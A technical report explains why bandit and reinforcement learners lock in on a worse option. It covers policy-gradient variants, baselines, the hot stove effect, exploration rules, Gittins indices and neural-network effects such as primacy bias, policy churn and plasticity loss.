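When the options are close, this guarantee is uninformative for a long time. In the running example, a learner that never left the incumbent would lose 0.05 successes per round, and the bound falls below that loss only after about 770,000 rounds. Actual performance seems much better. In the paper's simulations, the worst-case regret was around 0.9√n, or 900 successes in a million rounds.

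### Why sampled softmax gradients keep trying

Softmax policy gradient with sampled rewards resembles reward-inaction when rewards are 0 or 1. A failure leaves the logits unchanged. With two options, a success raises the chosen option's logit by the learning rate η times the probability of the other option, and lowers the other logit by the same amount.

Under reward-inaction, each incumbent success widens the distance between the logits by about γ, no matter how rare the challenger is. For this learner, a success widens it by 2ηx, where x is the challenger's share, so the updates shrink as the challenger becomes rarer. While the learner tries only the incumbent, 1/x therefore grows by about 2η with each success. The challenger's share falls like 1/n rather than exponentially, so its sum over all rounds is infinite and the learner is certain to try the challenger again.

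Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that the method converges to the best option with probability 1, even at a constant learning rate, and that its shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t. They note that this had not been proved before, although the algorithm is old. Their argument combines the "weak exploration" just described, in which no option's probability can fall faster than about 1/t, with the fact that the noise in the updates fades whenever progress becomes small. Noise also fades near the corners under reward-inaction, so lock-in depends on how fast the probability of the untried options falls, not on fading noise alone.

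The 2024 proof required a small learning rate chosen to suit the particular problem. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves convergence to the best option for any constant learning rate. It also mentions an earlier observation that softmax policies can learn even at a rate of 16,384.

A learner that eventually succeeds with probability 1 can still take extremely long to do so. At a learning rate of 10 in the running example, nearly half of all runs would not try the challenger at all in the first million rounds. Above a rate of about 0.6, the average wait for the next trial is infinite, although every individual wait ends. At a rate of 16,384, a single incumbent success in the first round would cut the challenger's probability from 1% to about 10^−144. The theorem still applies to that learner, but no one could distinguish it from a learner that is locked in.

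These proofs give each option its own logit. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) instead uses logits that are weighted sums of features the options share. It proves that the sampled method still converges to the best option with probability 1, given certain assumptions and a suitable constant learning rate. This is a step towards neural networks, whose logits also share parameters, but the result does not cover networks learning their own features.

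### Faster updates that commit too early

The natural gradient is much faster than softmax when the learner knows every average, but more prone to lock-in when the learner has to sample. Its sampled form adds η times the reward, divided by the option's probability, to the chosen option's logit. For an incumbent near 100%, dividing by the probability changes almost nothing, so each success adds about η and the challenger's share falls exponentially, as it does under reward-inaction. At η = 0.1 in the running example, the learner would never try the challenger in about 88% of runs. In the others, a single challenger success would add 10 to its logit and raise its probability from 1% to over 99% in one round.

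*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this learner can lock in on any option with positive probability. The proof assumes that each option gives exactly its average reward every time, so one trial of the challenger would reveal its true value. The random choice of which option to try is therefore enough to cause lock-in, even without unlucky results. Trying a fixed number of options per update instead of one does not remove the problem.

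Update rules can be compared by their committal rate, which describes how fast the combined probability of all other options falls when the learner tries the same option in every round. If that probability falls like 1/t^α after t rounds, the committal rate is α, and if it falls exponentially, the rate is infinite. A learner can be certain of reaching the best option only if its committal rate for every worse option is at most 1. Softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1, and the natural gradient has an infinite rate. Reward-inaction has an infinite rate with a constant step. With the step 1/(n + 1), its rate equals the success rate of the option being tried, which is 0.8 for the incumbent.

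A low committal rate is necessary but not sufficient, since a learner that never updates has a rate of zero and never improves. But a high rate makes learning fast once the learner has found the best option. Mei, Dai and colleagues prove a theorem about this tradeoff for methods that commit equally fast to the best option and to at least one worse option. Such a method can either reach the best option with certainty, with a shortfall that shrinks no faster than 1/t, or have a chance of converging faster, in which case it must also have a chance of failing. The theorem also assumes that trying the best option never leaves the learner less committed to it than trying something else would.

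Running several fast learners and keeping the best reduces the risk of ending up with the worse option. Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that for the natural gradient, the number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance that all of them fail. This saves time but not necessarily trials. With reward-inaction at γ = 0.01, about 88% of runs lock in on the worse option, so it takes 36 runs to reduce the chance that all fail to 1%. At 9,190 rounds each, they use a total of about 330,000 rounds, nearly the same as one run with the smaller step of 0.00027.

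Mei, Dai and colleagues also use the theorem to explain why practitioners often have to repeat training with different random seeds. Popular methods such as TRPO and PPO, which limit how far each update can move the policy, are based on the natural gradient, so by this explanation some failed runs are unavoidable. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the analysis omits the limits on update size, whose effect they describe as an open question. Practical systems also subtract a baseline from the reward, which can change the result entirely.

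### What a baseline changes

A baseline is a reference value that the learner subtracts from each reward, so that only results above it count as good. It has no effect when gradients are exact. When rewards are sampled, people usually use one to reduce the variance of the updates, but *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that variance is a poor guide to where the learner ends up. With the baseline that minimises variance, a natural-gradient learner can still converge to a worse option, while some larger baselines guarantee that it converges to the best one. The paper calls the first behaviour committal and the second non-committal.

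If each option in the running example always gives its average reward, the size of the baseline determines whether the learner can lock in on the incumbent. With a baseline of 0.5 it can, because the incumbent's reward of 0.80 always counts as a good result. With a baseline of 0.82, the incumbent's reward is always below the baseline and the challenger's is always above it, so every trial of either option makes the challenger more likely to be chosen. Mei, Dai and colleagues confirm that a natural-gradient learner with such a baseline reaches the best option with certainty and exponentially fast. This escapes their trade-off, but only because whoever set the baseline already knew that it should lie between 0.80 and 0.85. With a baseline of 0.90, both rewards are below the baseline, and the policy never settles on either option.

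A more natural baseline is the policy's current average reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that with this baseline, the sampled natural gradient converges to the best option with probability 1. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so variance cannot explain the difference. The baseline works by making the learner less aggressive. As an incumbent's probability approaches 100%, the policy's average reward approaches the incumbent's reward, and the difference between them, which drives the update, goes to zero. Repeated trials then raise the incumbent's logit only logarithmically, and the probability of the other options falls no faster than 1/t. When the learner finds a better option, the average rises above the incumbent's reward, and the incumbent starts to lose probability.

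When rewards are noisy, the proof also requires a special learning rate, proportional to the chosen option's probability and to the gap between its true average reward and the policy's. This rate cancels the natural gradient's division by that probability and removes most of its speed. In the running example, the learner's average path becomes the same as that of ordinary softmax policy gradient with a learning rate of 1, but the learner follows it 320 times more slowly, so the challenger would overtake after about 346,000 rounds instead of 1,082.

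The paper's simulation shows a similar wait. It used 20 options, with average rewards of about 0.97 for the best and 0.95 for the second-best, and noise that moved each reward up or down by 3. The second-best option started with 88% of the probability. The policy's average reward quickly reached 0.95 and stayed there for about eight million iterations before the learner switched to the best option.

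Both the baseline and the learning rate in this proof depend on the true average rewards, which a real learner does not know. It would have to estimate them from its own trials, and it would have very few trials of an option it rarely chose. The paper leaves the effect of an estimated baseline open.

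## Why a learner misjudges an option it seldom tries, and when staying put is right

Many learners, unlike policy-gradient ones, estimate each option's average reward, usually by averaging its results so far, and choose by comparing the estimates. Their difficulty is too little data rather than slow updating. They try an option less often when they estimate it to be worse, so their estimate of it rests on fewer trials and is less reliable.

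### How underestimates survive

Suppose the challenger's true success rate is 85% and the incumbent's is 80%. A learner tries the challenger once, then runs ten more trials if it succeeds but only one more if it fails. The expected average over all the challenger's trials, including the first, is 86.4% after a first success and 42.5% after a first failure. Weighted by how often each happens, the expected estimate is 79.8%, slightly below the incumbent's 80%. The challenger's lead disappears even though every trial was fair and the learner only took averages.

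The loss occurs because an unlucky first result keeps more weight than a lucky one. A lucky first result ends up as one trial in eleven, while an unlucky one remains half of what the learner knows. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove lid and then avoids cold ones too. They argue that the effect biases learners against risky and new options, and that people often mistake this bias for a trait, such as risk aversion or dislike of change.

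In its original form the effect required the learner to avoid the disappointing option altogether. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that trying it less often is enough, which is the situation of a learner that still picks the challenger in 1% of rounds. For any distribution of rewards, if a higher first average leads to a larger second sample, the final average is too low in expectation. With normally distributed rewards of standard deviation σ, a first sample of k trials, and then h more if the first average is above the true mean or l more if it is below, the bias is

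−σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)).

With k = 2, h = 10, l = 1 and σ = 1, the bias is −0.141, and about 59% of learners underestimate the option. The bias grows with σ, so when two options are equally good, learners on average underestimate the more variable one by more. The bias shrinks as trials accumulate, and it reverses for a learner that investigates bad results more thoroughly than good ones.

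A learner could try to protect itself by trusting small samples less. Bayesian learners do this automatically because they start from a prior belief and move away from it only as far as the evidence warrants. Denrell shows that their beliefs are right on average but that most of them still end up too pessimistic. In his simulations, options were equally likely to be above or below zero, yet between 53% and 58% of learners ended up believing theirs was below. The average stays right because the optimists, who sampled more, hold more extreme beliefs than the pessimists. A correct average does little to help a single learner that has to pick an option. Experiments have also found this tendency toward pessimism in people.

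### A short test barely helps

The purest case is a greedy learner, which always picks the option with the highest estimate. Suppose again that it knows the incumbent's 80% exactly, and that it drops the challenger for good if the challenger averages below 80% after a fixed-length trial.

A learner that drops the challenger when its observed success rate falls below 80% will wrongly drop it 15% of the time after one trial, 16% after five, and 17% after twenty. The chance can be much higher for numbers of trials in between. After four trials it is 48%, because a single failure lowers the observed rate to 75%. After five trials, a single failure leaves the rate at exactly 80%, so the learner keeps the challenger. Even after a hundred trials, the chance of wrongly dropping it is 7%.

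A learner that reconsiders after every trial does worse still. The challenger's estimated success rate stays at 80% or above only if it has at least four successes for each failure after every trial. The probability that the ratio never falls below this is 5Δ divided by the challenger's true success rate, or 29% in the running example, so the greedy learner eventually drops the better option in 71% of runs. If the challenger's true rate were 81%, the learner would drop it in 94% of runs.

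Most greedy learners also have to estimate the incumbent's value, so a bad run can pull its average below the challenger's and lead the learner to try the challenger again. This does not always happen. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives the classic example, in which each option gets one trial and the better one fails while the other succeeds. The better option's average then stays at zero and the other's can never fall to zero, so the learner never tries the better option again. With success rates of 85% and 80%, this happens in 12% of runs. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) includes a more general result as an exercise. After any fixed number of initial trials of each option, the chance that a greedy learner never returns to the better one is at least of the order of Δ, and it can be far higher.

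A learner can settle on the wrong option even if it knows in advance how the options' rewards are related, so that a trial of one gives information about the others. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) calls such an option a decoy. It would be the best option under some wrong but possible set of rewards, and its own results fit that set perfectly. If early trials of the other options also happen to fit that set, the learner keeps choosing the decoy and never sees a result that reveals its mistake. For ordinary bandits with a handful of options, *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* describes failure with positive probability as typical.

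Lock-in under the linear reward-inaction rule builds up over many rounds, but a greedy learner can lock in after a single comparison.

### What certainty costs

How many trials would settle the question properly? A standard calculation fixes two error rates in advance. Let the learner wrongly adopt a challenger that is no better than 80% at most 5% of the time, and correctly adopt one at 85% at least 80% of the time. The number of trials required is

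n = [(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 370,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points of the normal distribution that correspond to the two error rates. The learner adopts the challenger if it succeeds in at least 309 of the 370 trials.

A learner that tries the challenger in 1% of rounds needs 37,000 rounds to collect 370 trials. The number of trials needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap between the two options, so a challenger at 81% would take about 9,800 trials, or almost a million rounds. A learner that tries the challenger only by accident will therefore take longest to detect small improvements, but it also loses least per round while it waits for those.

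The learner could instead run the 370 trials in a row. If the challenger's success rate is 75%, the learner loses 370 × 0.05, or about 18.5 successes, and almost certainly goes back to the incumbent afterwards. If the rate is 85%, the learner gains 18.5 successes during the test and, if the challenger passes, another 0.05 per round from then on. If the learner spreads the trials over 37,000 rounds, it loses the same 18.5 successes when the challenger is worse, and when the challenger is better, it forgoes about 1,800 successes before the test ends.

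So a learner that considers 75% and 85% equally likely should run the test immediately. One that gives the challenger only a 10% chance of being better expects to lose 14.8 successes during the test and needs about 3,700 further rounds to recover them. That loss is small if the learner will face the same choice tens of thousands of times.

Stopping a test early saves trials. Nobody would run all 370 trials of an option that failed in 60 of the first hundred, and Denrell grants that a fixed sample is not sensible in such a case. But stopping after bad results and continuing after good ones produces the hot stove effect, so the averages from such a test need correcting before anyone compares them.

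The same conflict is sharper in medicine, where each trial of an option is a patient's treatment. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, compared bandit rules with ordinary randomisation in simulated trials. The bandit rules gave more patients the better treatment but had low statistical power, so they often failed to establish which treatment was better. To address this, Villar and colleagues proposed giving a fixed share of patients the standard treatment and using a bandit rule to allocate the rest among the experimental ones.

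### Rules that return to a neglected option

Denrell and March note that anything that weakens the habit of repeating success also weakens the hot stove effect. Slow adaptation, imprecise choices and poor recall of past results all do this, but they also make a learner hold on longer to options that really are bad. The standard exploration rules of machine learning deliberately add imprecision and differ in where they add it.

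The simplest exploration rule is epsilon-greedy. *Understanding the stochastic dynamics of sequential decision-making processes* (Li and Yeung, 2022) describes it as picking the option with the best estimate with probability 1 − ε and a random option otherwise. With two options and ε = 0.02, a challenger with the lower estimate still gets 1% of the rounds, as in the running example. If its first trial failed, it needs on average 16 more trials to bring its estimate back to 80%, which takes about 1,600 rounds. The rule never stops trying an option entirely, but it also never stops exploring, and it explores hopeless options as often as promising ones.

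A second rule chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × estimate), where a larger β means less exploration. This is the same softmax as before, with estimates in place of trained logits. The rule distinguishes hopeless options from promising ones, but it ignores how many trials each estimate is based on. It therefore treats a challenger that failed its only trial the same as one that failed a thousand times. Both have an estimate of zero, and with β = 15 the learner returns to such a challenger about once in 160,000 rounds.

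Upper-confidence-bound rules (UCB) take the amount of evidence into account. The learner adds a bonus to each estimate and picks the option with the highest total,

estimate + c × √(ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried the option, t is the total number of trials of all options, and c sets the strength of exploration. Suppose that after 10,000 rounds the incumbent has succeeded in 7,920 of 9,900 trials and the challenger, through bad luck, in only 75 of 100. With c = 1, the incumbent's total is 0.80 + √(9.21/9,900) = 0.83. The challenger's is 0.75 + √(9.21/100) = 1.05, so the learner tries the challenger next. If the challenger's average stayed at 75%, the learner would run about 1,300 more trials of it in a row before it went back. A learner with this rule would never have reached a 99-to-1 split on such evidence.

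While the learner ignores an option, n stays fixed but t grows, so the ln t term slowly raises the bonus until the learner tries the option again. With a bonus of constant width, an ignored option's total would never change. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) analyses this case for a sequence of people who each choose once, after seeing the results of everyone before them. If their confidence intervals have a constant width, set by a parameter η, the chance that nearly all of them choose the worse option is at least e^(−O(η)), so it falls no faster than exponentially in η. To reduce that chance to one in T over T rounds, η has to grow with the logarithm of T. The paper gives this as the reason UCB rules need what looks like extreme optimism.

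In Thompson sampling, the learner explores by drawing a plausible success rate for each option from its current belief about that option, then picking the option with the highest draw. It repeats this every round. If all success rates seemed equally likely at first, a challenger whose only trial failed produces a draw above 80% in 4% of rounds. A challenger with five successes in ten trials does so in 1.2% of rounds. The learner returns quickly to an option it knows little about, but becomes less likely to pick it as bad evidence accumulates.

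Neither UCB nor Thompson sampling permanently stops trying the better option, but both can go a very long time without trying it after an unlucky start. For example, UCB with c = 0.3 wastes far fewer trials than with c = 1, but if a challenger succeeds in only five of its first ten trials, its next trial comes after about 32,000 rounds. A challenger with a true success rate of 85% gets this result in about one run in a hundred. With ten successes in twenty trials, the next trial would come after about 490 million rounds. The wait grows exponentially with the number of bad trials because the bonus grows only with the logarithm of time.

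Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that this weakness is general. Researchers usually tune such algorithms to minimise average regret, which in the best ones grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds. For these algorithms, the chance that regret exceeds a large amount x is roughly 1/x. Bad runs are therefore rare, but their regret can be enormous. They most often happen when the best option performs below its average in its first few trials and the learner then seldom tries it. Li and Yeung reach the same explanation by calculating the whole distribution of regret over short periods. They found that the distribution has separate humps and that the high-regret runs result from an unlucky first result from the best option.

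Fan and Glynn's theorem holds for essentially all continuous reward distributions. With other rewards, such as the successes and failures of the running example, the chance of regret above x can be smaller than 1/x. If the best option's rewards vary more than the algorithm's designer assumed, or successive rewards are correlated, even the average regret can grow almost in proportion to time. The remedy is more exploration, though this increases regret in every ordinary run. If the learner explores 1 + b times as much, the chance of regret above x falls to about 1/x^(1+b).

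### When the incumbent deserves to stay

Persistence, which this report has so far treated as an error, is often the right decision even when the neglected option is better, because the learner doesn't know it is better and finding out would lose more reward than it gains. With 1,000 rounds left, the learner that gave the challenger a 10% chance should not begin the 370-trial test, because the test needs about 4,000 rounds in total to break even.

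Discounting works like a short horizon. If a reward one round later is worth a fraction d of a reward now, a permanent gain of 0.05 per round is worth 0.05/(1 − d), which is 5 successes at d = 0.99 and 0.2 at d = 0.75. In 1974, Gittins and Jones found exactly how much exploration this justifies when the options don't affect one another. Each option gets a number, now called the Gittins index, and the optimal learner always picks the option with the highest index.

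Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, computes the index by comparing the uncertain option with a safe one that pays a known amount λ every round. The value of having the uncertain option available, over and above the safe one, is

V = max{ m − λ + d × E[V′], 0 },

where m is the success rate the learner currently expects and V′ is the same value after one more result. The zero stands for retiring to the safe option. The index is the smallest λ at which V is zero, in other words the safe payment that would just persuade the learner to stop experimenting. It exceeds m, because a good result can lead to many more trials and a bad one costs only a single round.

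The incumbent with its known 80% is a safe option of this kind. Villar and colleagues tabulate the index for d = 0.99 and a learner that initially considers all success rates equally likely. Set against 0.80, some of their values give these decisions:

| Challenger's record | Gittins index | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|
| Untried | 0.870 | Try the challenger |
| One failure | 0.701 | Incumbent, for good |
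| One success, one failure | 0.784 | Incumbent, for good |
| Two successes, one failure | 0.827 | Try the challenger |
| Four successes, two failures | 0.797 | Incumbent, for good |
| Five successes, two failures | 0.818 | Try the challenger |

Once the learner settles on the safe option, it never returns to the challenger. *The Gittins Index* (2025) describes each option as a coin whose state is the learner's belief about it, and that belief changes only when the learner flips the coin. Edwards points out that once the safe option is the better choice given the learner's beliefs, nothing changes the comparison. A challenger at 85% would be dropped permanently within six trials in 36% of runs. This is lock-in as defined in this report, even though the learner is following the best possible policy for its beliefs and discount rate.

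A more impatient learner never tries the challenger at all. The glossary entry *Gittens Index* (2019) reprints values from Gittins's 1979 paper for a discount factor of 0.75, at which an untried option has an index of 0.62. That is well below the incumbent's 0.80, so the optimal learner stays with the incumbent from the first round and learns nothing about the challenger.

These conclusions depend on the learner's prior belief. A learner that considers all success rates equally likely gives an untried challenger only a one-in-five chance of beating 80%. If it had reason to expect a success rate near 85%, it would be much more willing to keep trying the challenger after an early failure.

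Like a UCB total, the Gittins index adds a premium for uncertainty to an estimate, and *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) makes the connection precise for normally distributed rewards. But while the learner ignores an option, the option's UCB total rises with time and its Gittins index doesn't. Villar and colleagues attribute this difference to the learner's objective, since a learner whose average regret per round must vanish in the long run has to keep sampling every option forever, whereas one that maximises discounted reward can stop. So whether permanently neglecting an option counts as a failure depends on how much the learner's designer cares about the distant future.

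The case for the incumbent is stronger still when switching itself loses successes. If changing over loses the equivalent of 50 successes, a gap of 0.05 takes 1,000 rounds to make up the loss. With a discount factor of 0.99, that gap is worth only 5 successes in total, so if switching loses more than that, staying is right even for a learner that knows the challenger is better. Switching losses also favor testing the challenger in one uninterrupted block. If each switch loses a tenth of a success, a block of 370 trials loses 0.2 successes to switching there and back, while 370 isolated trials lose 74, which makes occasional random exploration the most wasteful way to gather the evidence.

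### Options that improve with practice

These calculations all assume fixed success rates, so they leave out Levitt and March's competency trap. *Why Firms Should Be Wary of Sticking With What They Know*, published by Wharton's Mack Institute, warns managers about the commercial version, in which firms repeat what succeeded before and miss new products and markets.

Suppose the challenger starts at 76% and improves steadily to 85% over its first 200 trials. If the learner practises it without interruption, it matches the incumbent's 80% after about 89 trials, at a loss of fewer than two successes. If the learner tries it only once in a hundred rounds, reaching 80% takes about 8,900 rounds, assuming the learner forgets nothing between trials. Even the 370-trial test is unreliable here, because the poor early results pull the challenger's average down to about 82.6%. The challenger passes only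 about a third of the time, although it has been running at 85% for the last 170 trials. The learner would do better to judge it by its recent results alone.

*Revisiting the competency trap* (Denrell and Le Mens, 2020) shows that learners can fall into this trap without being short-sighted or exploring too little. The learner in their model is rational, looks ahead, and follows the optimal strategy for balancing exploration against exploitation. It chooses between options with identical expected values, some of which start high and decline with practice while others start low and improve. It still comes to prefer the ones that start high.

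They attribute this to the asymmetry behind the hot stove effect. The learner keeps using an option that starts well and finds out how good it is, but may leave one that starts badly before the improvement shows. An option that improves with practice tends to have its failures first. The table above illustrates how strongly order can matter, though its learner assumes fixed success rates. After four successes and then a failure, the index is 0.87 and the learner carries on. If the failure comes first, the learner stops after one trial and never sees the four successes.

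Denrell and Le Mens conclude that a wide range of selection systems, including optimally designed ones, will be biased against late bloomers. This bias is therefore poor evidence that a learner explores too little. Guaranteeing every new option a fixed number of practice trials before any comparison can help late bloomers survive, but it also uses those trials on all the options that never improve.

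## Experiments with neural networks in games and image tasks

In most of the calculations so far, each option had its own logit or estimate, and trying an option changed only that number. A neural network computes all its choices from the same parameters, so a single update also shifts the policy in other situations and for options the learner did not try.

### How sharing lifts or holds down a rare option

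The simplest model of sharing is the one with linear features, where training changes only the weights that turn an option's fixed list of features into its logit. Under softmax policy gradient with exact averages, the logit of option a then moves at the rate

Σ k(a, b) × π(b) × U(b),

where the sum runs over all options b, and k(a, b) measures how far the features of a and b overlap. If different options don't overlap at all, this reduces to the earlier rule, π(a) × U(a). A neural network behaves in roughly the same way over a short stretch of training, but its overlaps change as it learns.

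Suppose the learner in the running example meets two situations, A and B, equally often. It tries the challenger in 1% of rounds in A and 50% of rounds in B, and a tenth of each update carries over to the other situation. Trials in A raise the challenger's logit in A at a rate of about 0.0005, and trials in B add 0.00125. Sharing therefore makes that logit rise 3.5 times as fast.

If the challenger succeeded only 75% of the time in B, the same overlap would subtract 0.00125. The learner would then become less likely to choose the challenger in A, where it is the better option, until it had mostly stopped choosing the challenger in B.

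Learning is slower when the two options have overlapping features. If their feature vectors have length 1 and a dot product of 0.9, the difference between their logits grows at a tenth of the speed it would without overlap, and the better option overtakes the other after about 10,800 units of time instead of 1,082.

With more than two options, shared parameters can stop the learner permanently, even with exact gradients, which have no sampling noise. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* gives an example with four options that earn 9, 8, 7 and 6, each described by two features. With the original features, the learner reaches the best option from any start. If the options earning 8 and 7 swap features, it fails from some starts, whatever the learning rate. After the swap, every update that raises the logit of the option earning 8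 by one lowers that of the best option by two. Learning to avoid the two worst options therefore drives the probability of the best one toward zero. With a separate logit for each option, the learner would be delayed but would still reach the best one.

The paper proves that exact gradients, with a small enough learning rate, always find the best option if the features meet two conditions:

- Some weighted sum of the features ranks the options in the same order as their rewards.
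- For any option i that is better than both j and k, the step in feature space from j to i does not point away from the step from k to the best option. In symbols, ⟨φᵢ − φⱼ, φ_best − φₖ⟩ ≥ 0, where φ is an option's feature list. The product must be strictly positive if i is the best option or if j and k are the same.

The swapped example violates the ranking condition. In another of the paper's examples, the features can reproduce the rewards exactly, but the learner can still fail because the condition on directions does not hold. So how accurately the features can represent the rewards is a poor guide to whether the learner will succeed. The paper also corrects a condition published in 2023, after the researchers who published it found a counterexample. The new conditions are hard to check for a neural network because they assume fixed features and require knowing how the rewards rank.

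### Where the gated update fails

Sharing parameters between situations can also make the gated gradient fail, which Mei and Osband analysed as a faster way out of corners. Their counterexample has two equally likely situations and one parameter, which sets the probability p of a risky action in both. The risky action earns 10 in one situation and −100 in the other, while the safe action always earns 0. The policy's average reward is therefore −45p, which is highest when p is zero.

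The ordinary gradient changes the parameter at the rate −45p(1 − p), which is always negative, so p falls to zero. With the gate at zero temperature, the rate is

5p(1 − p)(1 − 11p),

which is positive when p is below 1/11 and negative when it is above. The learner settles at 1/11 and loses about 4.1 per round indefinitely. The gate discards every result that is worse than the policy's average in its situation, including the −100. What remains is a push towards the risky action where it earns 10 and a push towards the safe action where that one looks good by comparison, and the two cancel at 1/11. At a temperature of 1, the learner settles near 0.116.

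Making the catastrophe worse doesn't solve the problem. If the loss were −1,000, the zero-temperature learner would settle at 1/101, and its average loss would rise slightly, to 4.9 per round. The failure requires an action that is good in one situation and bad in another, parameters that link the two situations, and a gate that suppresses the larger correction.

### Handwritten digits as a bandit

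Mei and Osband tested whether sharing causes such trouble in an ordinary network by turning MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into a bandit problem. Each of the 60,000 training images was a situation, and the ten digits were the options. The learner chose one digit and received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 otherwise. The policy was a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units each.

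Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the network to give the same digit for every image. This pretraining lasted 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps, and longer pretraining brought the policy closer to always choosing that digit. They then trained the network for 10,000 steps with either the ordinary or the gated gradient, in 100 runs per setting (ten random seeds for each of the ten digits).

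The ordinary gradient's final error rose steadily with longer pretraining, while the gated gradient's stayed flat. The gated method recovered even after the longest pretraining, so the network could evidently still learn. The ordinary method's difficulty must therefore come largely from how it weighted the rewards.

The test is less informative about small improvements because the correct answer, though rarely tried, was often far better than the pretrained one. For about nine images in ten, the pretrained answer received a reward of 0 and the correct answer a reward of 1. Training also stopped at a preset point, so we don't know whether the ordinary gradient would have caught up later.

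The learner's choices don't affect which images it sees in this test, but in a game the policy also determines which situations come up next. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) showed in *Ray Interference* that shared parameters, combined with data the learner generates itself, can produce a series of plateaus in which the learner masters one thing at a time, even when learning several in parallel would be better.

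### Networks that cannot use their own data

Many systems for games and robot control keep a replay buffer, a store of past interactions that they train on repeatedly. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such systems can overfit their earliest experience so badly that later experience no longer helps. The term "primacy bias" refers to the human tendency to recall early information better than later information, according to Mila (2022), the Montreal institute behind the work.

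Nikishin and colleagues' most extreme experiment used Soft Actor-Critic, a common control algorithm, to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. The learner collected 100 interactions, updated its networks 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million further interactions, it had still not recovered. The researchers acknowledge that nobody would train a real system this way, but they found similar problems with milder settings.

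In one experiment, a learner that made nine updates per interaction performed poorly. The researchers gave its replay buffer to a freshly initialised copy, which learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The failing learner had therefore collected adequate data but could not learn from it.

Their remedy was to periodically reinitialise some or all of the network's layers while keeping the buffer. With the best settings for each, three algorithms improved by an average of 26% to 34% across their benchmark tasks. The resets helped little on tasks where the ordinary learner already succeeded, such as making a simulated cheetah run. Emptying the buffer as well badly hurt performance, because the new layers then had no stored experience to relearn from.

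Later work has questioned whether overfitting is the right explanation. According to *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026), Hussing and colleagues argued in 2024 that the value estimates diverge early in training because the first samples cover too few of the possible actions. These learners build each estimate partly on other estimates, so an error about an untried action can compound. On this account, too little sampling still contributes to the damage, but through runaway overestimates rather than the underestimates behind the hot stove effect.

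Bordne and Biedenkapp's own experiments support a mixture of the two explanations. They trained Soft Actor-Critic on three simulated movement tasks, with varying amounts of noise in the learner's observations. Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and their average advantage across all three grew with the noise. On the running task at the highest noise level, the value estimates of the learner without resets exploded. Learners also failed on a humanoid walking task, but without a comparable explosion in their value estimates. With three tasks and five runs per setting, the study is too small to show how common each kind of failure is.

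### Choices that change at every update

Networks can also be surprisingly unstable. Deep Q-networks (DQN), a family of game-playing systems, estimate the value of every possible action and normally pick the one with the highest value. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often the top action changes on Atari games. In a typical run, a single update changed it in about 10% of situations. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, the median answer was 1,000. Even in Pong, where the learner had stopped improving and was arguably playing perfectly, each update changed about 5% of its choices.

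These accidental changes turned out to serve as exploration. DQN usually explores by the epsilon-greedy rule, which here made 1% of moves random. When Schaul and colleagues removed those random moves after the first 2% of training, the learner still did well in many games. When they instead let an older copy of the network choose the moves, updating that copy only every 120,000 frames, performance sometimes dropped. Removing both sources of variety often made performance collapse.

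Churn occurs only when updates are noisy and each one can change the network's output in every situation. Holding the training data or the learning targets fixed barely reduced churn, but replacing the deep network with a linear function of fixed features greatly reduced it.

Churn may be more useful than random moves for trying out a slightly better action. Schaul and colleagues expect churn to favour actions whose estimated values are already close to the highest, and an algorithm that widened the gaps between estimates did reduce churn substantially. The agent would therefore frequently try a better action that the network rates just below its current choice, often for several moves in a row. Random moves may still be necessary if the network badly underestimates the better action, because churn would then rarely lead the agent to try it.

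*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) treats churn mainly as a problem. Each update on a small batch of data also changes the network's outputs for situations outside the batch. Errors in the values then alter the policy, which in turn affects the next values. The two kinds of churn compound and bias later updates. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because exploration seems to need only a little churn. Schaul and colleagues kept most of the benefit even when they refreshed the network that chose the moves just once every 1,000 updates or so. A designer could probably remove much of the churn without losing that benefit.

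A network can rely too heavily on its early data and still change its top action often, because when two estimates are close, a slight shift in one can change which action ranks first. This often makes no difference to the score. In Pong, for example, many moves are interchangeable while the ball is far away. Recovering from a bad start requires many coordinated changes in the same direction, so a network can keep swapping between near-equal actions while all its policies remain about equally bad. However, the 2022 studies used different algorithms, and neither measured both effects in the same network.

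### Loss of plasticity

Researchers now usually treat the primacy bias as a form of loss of plasticity, which is a trained network's declining ability to learn new things. One way to measure this decline is to give the network a small new fitting task and record how much of its error it removes in a fixed number of steps. Bordne and Biedenkapp did this throughout training and found that plasticity fell most sharply early on.

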